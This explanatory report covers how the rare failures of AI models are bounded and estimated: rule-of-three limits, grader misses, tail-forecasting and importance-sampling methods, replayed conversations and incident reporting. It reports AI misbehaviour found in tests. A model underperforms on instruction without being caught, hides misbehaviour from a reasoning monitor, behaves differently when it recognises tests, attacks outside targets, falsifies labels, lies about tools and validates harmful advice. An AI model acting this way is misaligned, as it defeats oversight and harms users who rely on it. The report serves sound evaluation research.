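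Benchmarks whose prompts differ from ordinary ones may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, because attackers' prompts differ from ordinary ones too. AdvBench's prompts may closely resemble real attacks, but nobody can check because there is no large public collection of them. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Even a small mismatch between test prompts and real ones can hide a large problem. Suppose a model fails whenever a user writes in a certain dialect, which appears in 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 50 real ones. A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of producing no failures, even though the model would fail about 20 million times in a billion uses. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a trigger rarely appears in the tests and the model otherwise behaves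 exactly like a safe one, no analysis of its test responses can reliably estimate the risk in use. Testers can include more prompts in the dialect, but only if they already suspect it might cause failures.

### Failures that graders miss

Developers often use another AI model to grade thousands of responses. Failures that the grader misses raise the upper bound on the failure rate, as unrecorded cases do in a drug trial. If the grader detects half of all failures, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 600,000 failures in a billion uses. If related prompts also halve the effective sample size, the bound rises to 1.2 million.

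Developers can plant known failures to measure how many a grader detects, but real failures may be harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public safety report on a model released in September, describes a monitor that judges misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning. Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning does. Astra could also underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to.

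### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which a drug cannot do. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

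Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 10,000 clean tests. Only the other 5,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound doubles to 0.06%. Dropping the tests in which the model mentions being tested only partly solves this, because it may recognise others without mentioning it.

A test can also overstate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw Astra attack simulated targets while considering in its reasoning that they might not be real. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake, it would not attack a real one.

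### How AI tests differ from drug trials

AI developers can repeat tests far more cheaply than drug companies can enrol patients. Apollo ran Astra through one simulated task 30,000 times during a three-day test period. Butler and Finelli had already noted that testing faster than real time makes extreme reliability easier to demonstrate for systems that handle few inputs. They added that someone must still check each answer, which can take longer than producing it.

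The number of times an AI model is used is also much larger than the number of people who take a drug. A developer would need 1.5 million clean tests to bound failures at 2,000 in a billion uses, while a drug trial would need 3,000 patients without a death to bound deaths at 2,000 among 2 million users.

Testers can also look for the hardest cases, whereas it would be unethical to seek out the patients a drug is most likely to kill. Kaur gives an invented example in which a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, that failure is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. Random prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models,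 its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model. Developers therefore need to know how often an attack works on models already known to be dangerous and on those known to be acceptable, but according to Kaur they almost never publish the rate for dangerous models.

Hard tests do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns of this for several of its own. A clean result on one hard test also does not reliably predict a clean result on another. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking challenges with unauthorised targets planted nearby, and Astra never attacked those targets. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

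A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but AI developers keep changing their models and the products built on them. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI was using it to run "dots", a new line of always-on agents. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that test evidence should apply only to one configuration of a model, including its instructions, tools and permissions, and should expire when a relevant part changes. Nobody has yet tested whether this would improve decisions. The concern is old. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

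### Zeros in a recent system card

A reader can calculate an upper bound only if the developer publishes the number of trials. The text of OpenAI's system card for Astra gives it for some zeros and not for others:

| Behaviour that testers never observed | Trials stated in the text | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that formed part of a broader harmful plan, in simulated use by OpenAI staff | 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 |
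| False data labels, after an explanation of the harm they would do (Apollo) | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Attempts to get round an automated safety reviewer | Not stated | Unknown |
| Attacks on the planted targets | Not stated | Unknown |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | Not stated | Unknown |
| Unprompted sabotage of AI safety research (AISI) | Not stated | Unknown |

The second bound applies only to prompts that include the explanation. When prompts left it out, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about eleven times the bound.

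Small differences are also hard to interpret when the number of trials isn't reported. In simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of tests without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 0.3% with the policy. The policy may have made disruptions slightly more common, or the difference may be due to chance. The 0.0% could also be rounded down from a few failures.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Many developers' reports have given readers less information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful output reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were.

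## Estimating AI failures too rare to appear in tests

When a model passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate but not an estimate. Testers can sometimes learn more because AI models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a thousand safe responses and then a harmful one. If testers measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, instead of recording a single pass or failure, they can tell which prompts came closest to failing.

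### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. In a large set of prompts, most of the danger usually comes from the few with the highest values. The method, developed mainly at Anthropic, has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
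2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the level that about one prompt in n exceeds.

High scores are rare, so the slope a is negative. Solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts:

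p(n) = exp(−C × n^(−k)), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of p(n) shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that 1 in 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the method shrinks it by a third of its current value each time n grows tenfold again.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
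|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If testers had taken one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. They would have learned only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 333.

For the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous information about each of 19 substances. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve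 to all the prompts was too low more than twice as often.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

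The method assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, although real attackers adapt to a model's responses. It also assumes that the pattern in the ten riskiest prompts continues far beyond them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this extrapolation to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and measurements near the surface would not reveal it. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million.

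### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing samples from a source in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to a model's responses to a single prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, generate k responses from the copy, and estimate the original model's failure rate as

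(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give that response.

In the invented example below, the original model can fail in two ways, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The last column shows how often each failure would appear, on average, in 500 responses from the copy.

| Failure | Probability in the original | Probability in the copy | Weight p/q | Cases in 500 responses |
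|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.00015 | 200 |
| B | 4 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0004 | 50 |

The weights add up to 200 × 0.00015 + 50 × 0.0004 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. If testers sampled 500 responses from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

In experiments on five small open models, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues report that 500 responses are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

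The estimate can be badly wrong if the copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose both models also have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure C. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000, but a sample of 500 would miss C 95% of the time and give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. If C did appear once, its weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. To reduce this error, the team blends the copy with the original and lets the original finish responses that the copy has begun.

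The evidence is also more limited for the rarest failures. The team checked its estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt, in which a 1-in-10,000 failure would appear only about once. It left out prompts whose ordinary responses included no failures.

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. When the team had 309 harmful requests reworded in 25 ways each, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several powers of ten. In one case it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests still predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. But the split was random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make prediction easier.

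Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal parameters, which most companies keep secret for their best models. It also requires a reliable way to tell which responses are failures.

### Estimating rare behaviour from responses alone

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's responses. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme responses, and varies them to find other prompts with responses at least as extreme. Repeating this finds increasingly rare behaviour.

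For example, the team estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write a response of at least 6,000 tokens (words or word fragments). About 10% of responses reached 492 tokens, 10% of those reached 1,022, and 10% of those reached 2,243. Of the responses that reached 2,243 tokens, 23.3% reached 6,000. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The team used 3,700 prompts to get this estimate. If they had tested the same number of random prompts instead, there would have been a 42% chance that no response reached 6,000 tokens.

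So far the method has measured only overlong and repetitive responses, not harmful ones. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens built with the help of a second AI model, and changing that model altered some estimates by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The results agreed with ordinary sampling in four comparisons, but the team does not claim they are accurate for much rarer behaviour. The method's developers also ran the tests, as with the other two methods.

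### Rerunning past conversations

None of these experiments used prompts from a model's everyday users. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations with a model it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
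2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an AI grader check the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that fail is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tools. Its exclusions included enterprise customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

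OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before releasing the model. It later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team first looked at the outcomes. The published results use these later forecasts. The team also corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes.

Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that can tell common from rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, GPT-5.2.

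In the planned statistical test, the simulation was no more accurate on average than that assumption either (p = 0.66), although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of these but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot know in advance which rates will change that much.

The simulation predicted changes more accurately than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of 13 large changes (92%), compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. For all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right on 20 and the challenging prompts on 16.

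The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

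In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of 3.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

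Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. An AI detector classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%). It correctly identified at least 98.9% of standard tests.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they work with files and websites that may have changed since the original session. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another AI model imitated the responses of the agents' tools. When that model had access to the original code and past tool responses, an AI judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

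### How rare a failure the audit could find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour above a certain rate. To check, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after release. They assumed the audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each type.

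The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type of misbehaviour has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Under the Poisson distribution, this requires an average of 20.0 cases, so the threshold is

20.0 / 700,000 = 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000

The rule of three would give 3/700,000, or about 1 in 233,000. That lower figure applies to one type of failure that is named in advance and that the auditors would recognise from a single case. Requiring ten cases instead of one raises the numerator from 3.0 to 15.7, and also allowing for ten types of failure raises it to 20.0.

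The audit found no new types of misbehaviour, but one just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations. There is also little evidence that the audit finds every type that appears ten times. The main evidence is a retrospective test in which it found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in simulated conversations with an earlier model.

Simulations run before release have the same difficulty with very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for that choice, which would be importance sampling applied to prompts.

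### What developers' logs can show

After release, developers can log every use of a model and so calculate a failure rate, which regulators cannot do from spontaneous reports about drugs. But developers still have to find the failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million uses, and a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless uses. Among a billion uses, it would flag about 100 failures and 100,000 harmless uses, or about 1,000 false alarms for each failure.

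People outside the company seldom see these numbers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The developers averaged 15% for disclosing how people use their models and with what effects, their lowest score in any area.

Outside researchers can run a weaker version of OpenAI's simulation on public data. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat dataset in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

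### Collecting reports of AI failures

Another option is to collect reports of harm, as drug regulators do. The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends requiring developers to report certain incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It advises starting with a narrow list of harms, because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes been overwhelmed by irrelevant reports, and widening the list as evidence accumulates. Bommasani and colleagues warn that incidents can be underreported even when reporting is mandatory, as happened with vaccine reactions.

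They also suggest that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would be a bad trade for rare failures, which testing is most likely to miss.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a reporting system modelled partly on the US database of vaccine reactions. People would report problems with a particular AI system, analysts would look for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. As far as they know, no public reporting system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, which makes it hard to learn how any one system behaves.

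An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 illustrates the value of users' reports. Users complained on social media that the updated model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand and reversed the update about a week later. The reports worked partly because the examples were easy to share. A failure that affects few people, or is less entertaining, might never attract attention that way.

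Dai and colleagues note that a developer running such a system would have the most information but could ignore the results. An outside organisation would know almost nothing beyond the reports and would need usage data to work out how common a problem was. If it collected reports on many models, it could use disproportionality analysis to compare them, but publicity would distort the results, as it does for drugs.

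### Incident-reporting laws

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that cover incident reporting for the most capable AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, draws on recommendations from the group behind the California report, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published while the bill was before the legislature.

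SB 53 is narrower than an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, which Wiener called a mistake. In November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).
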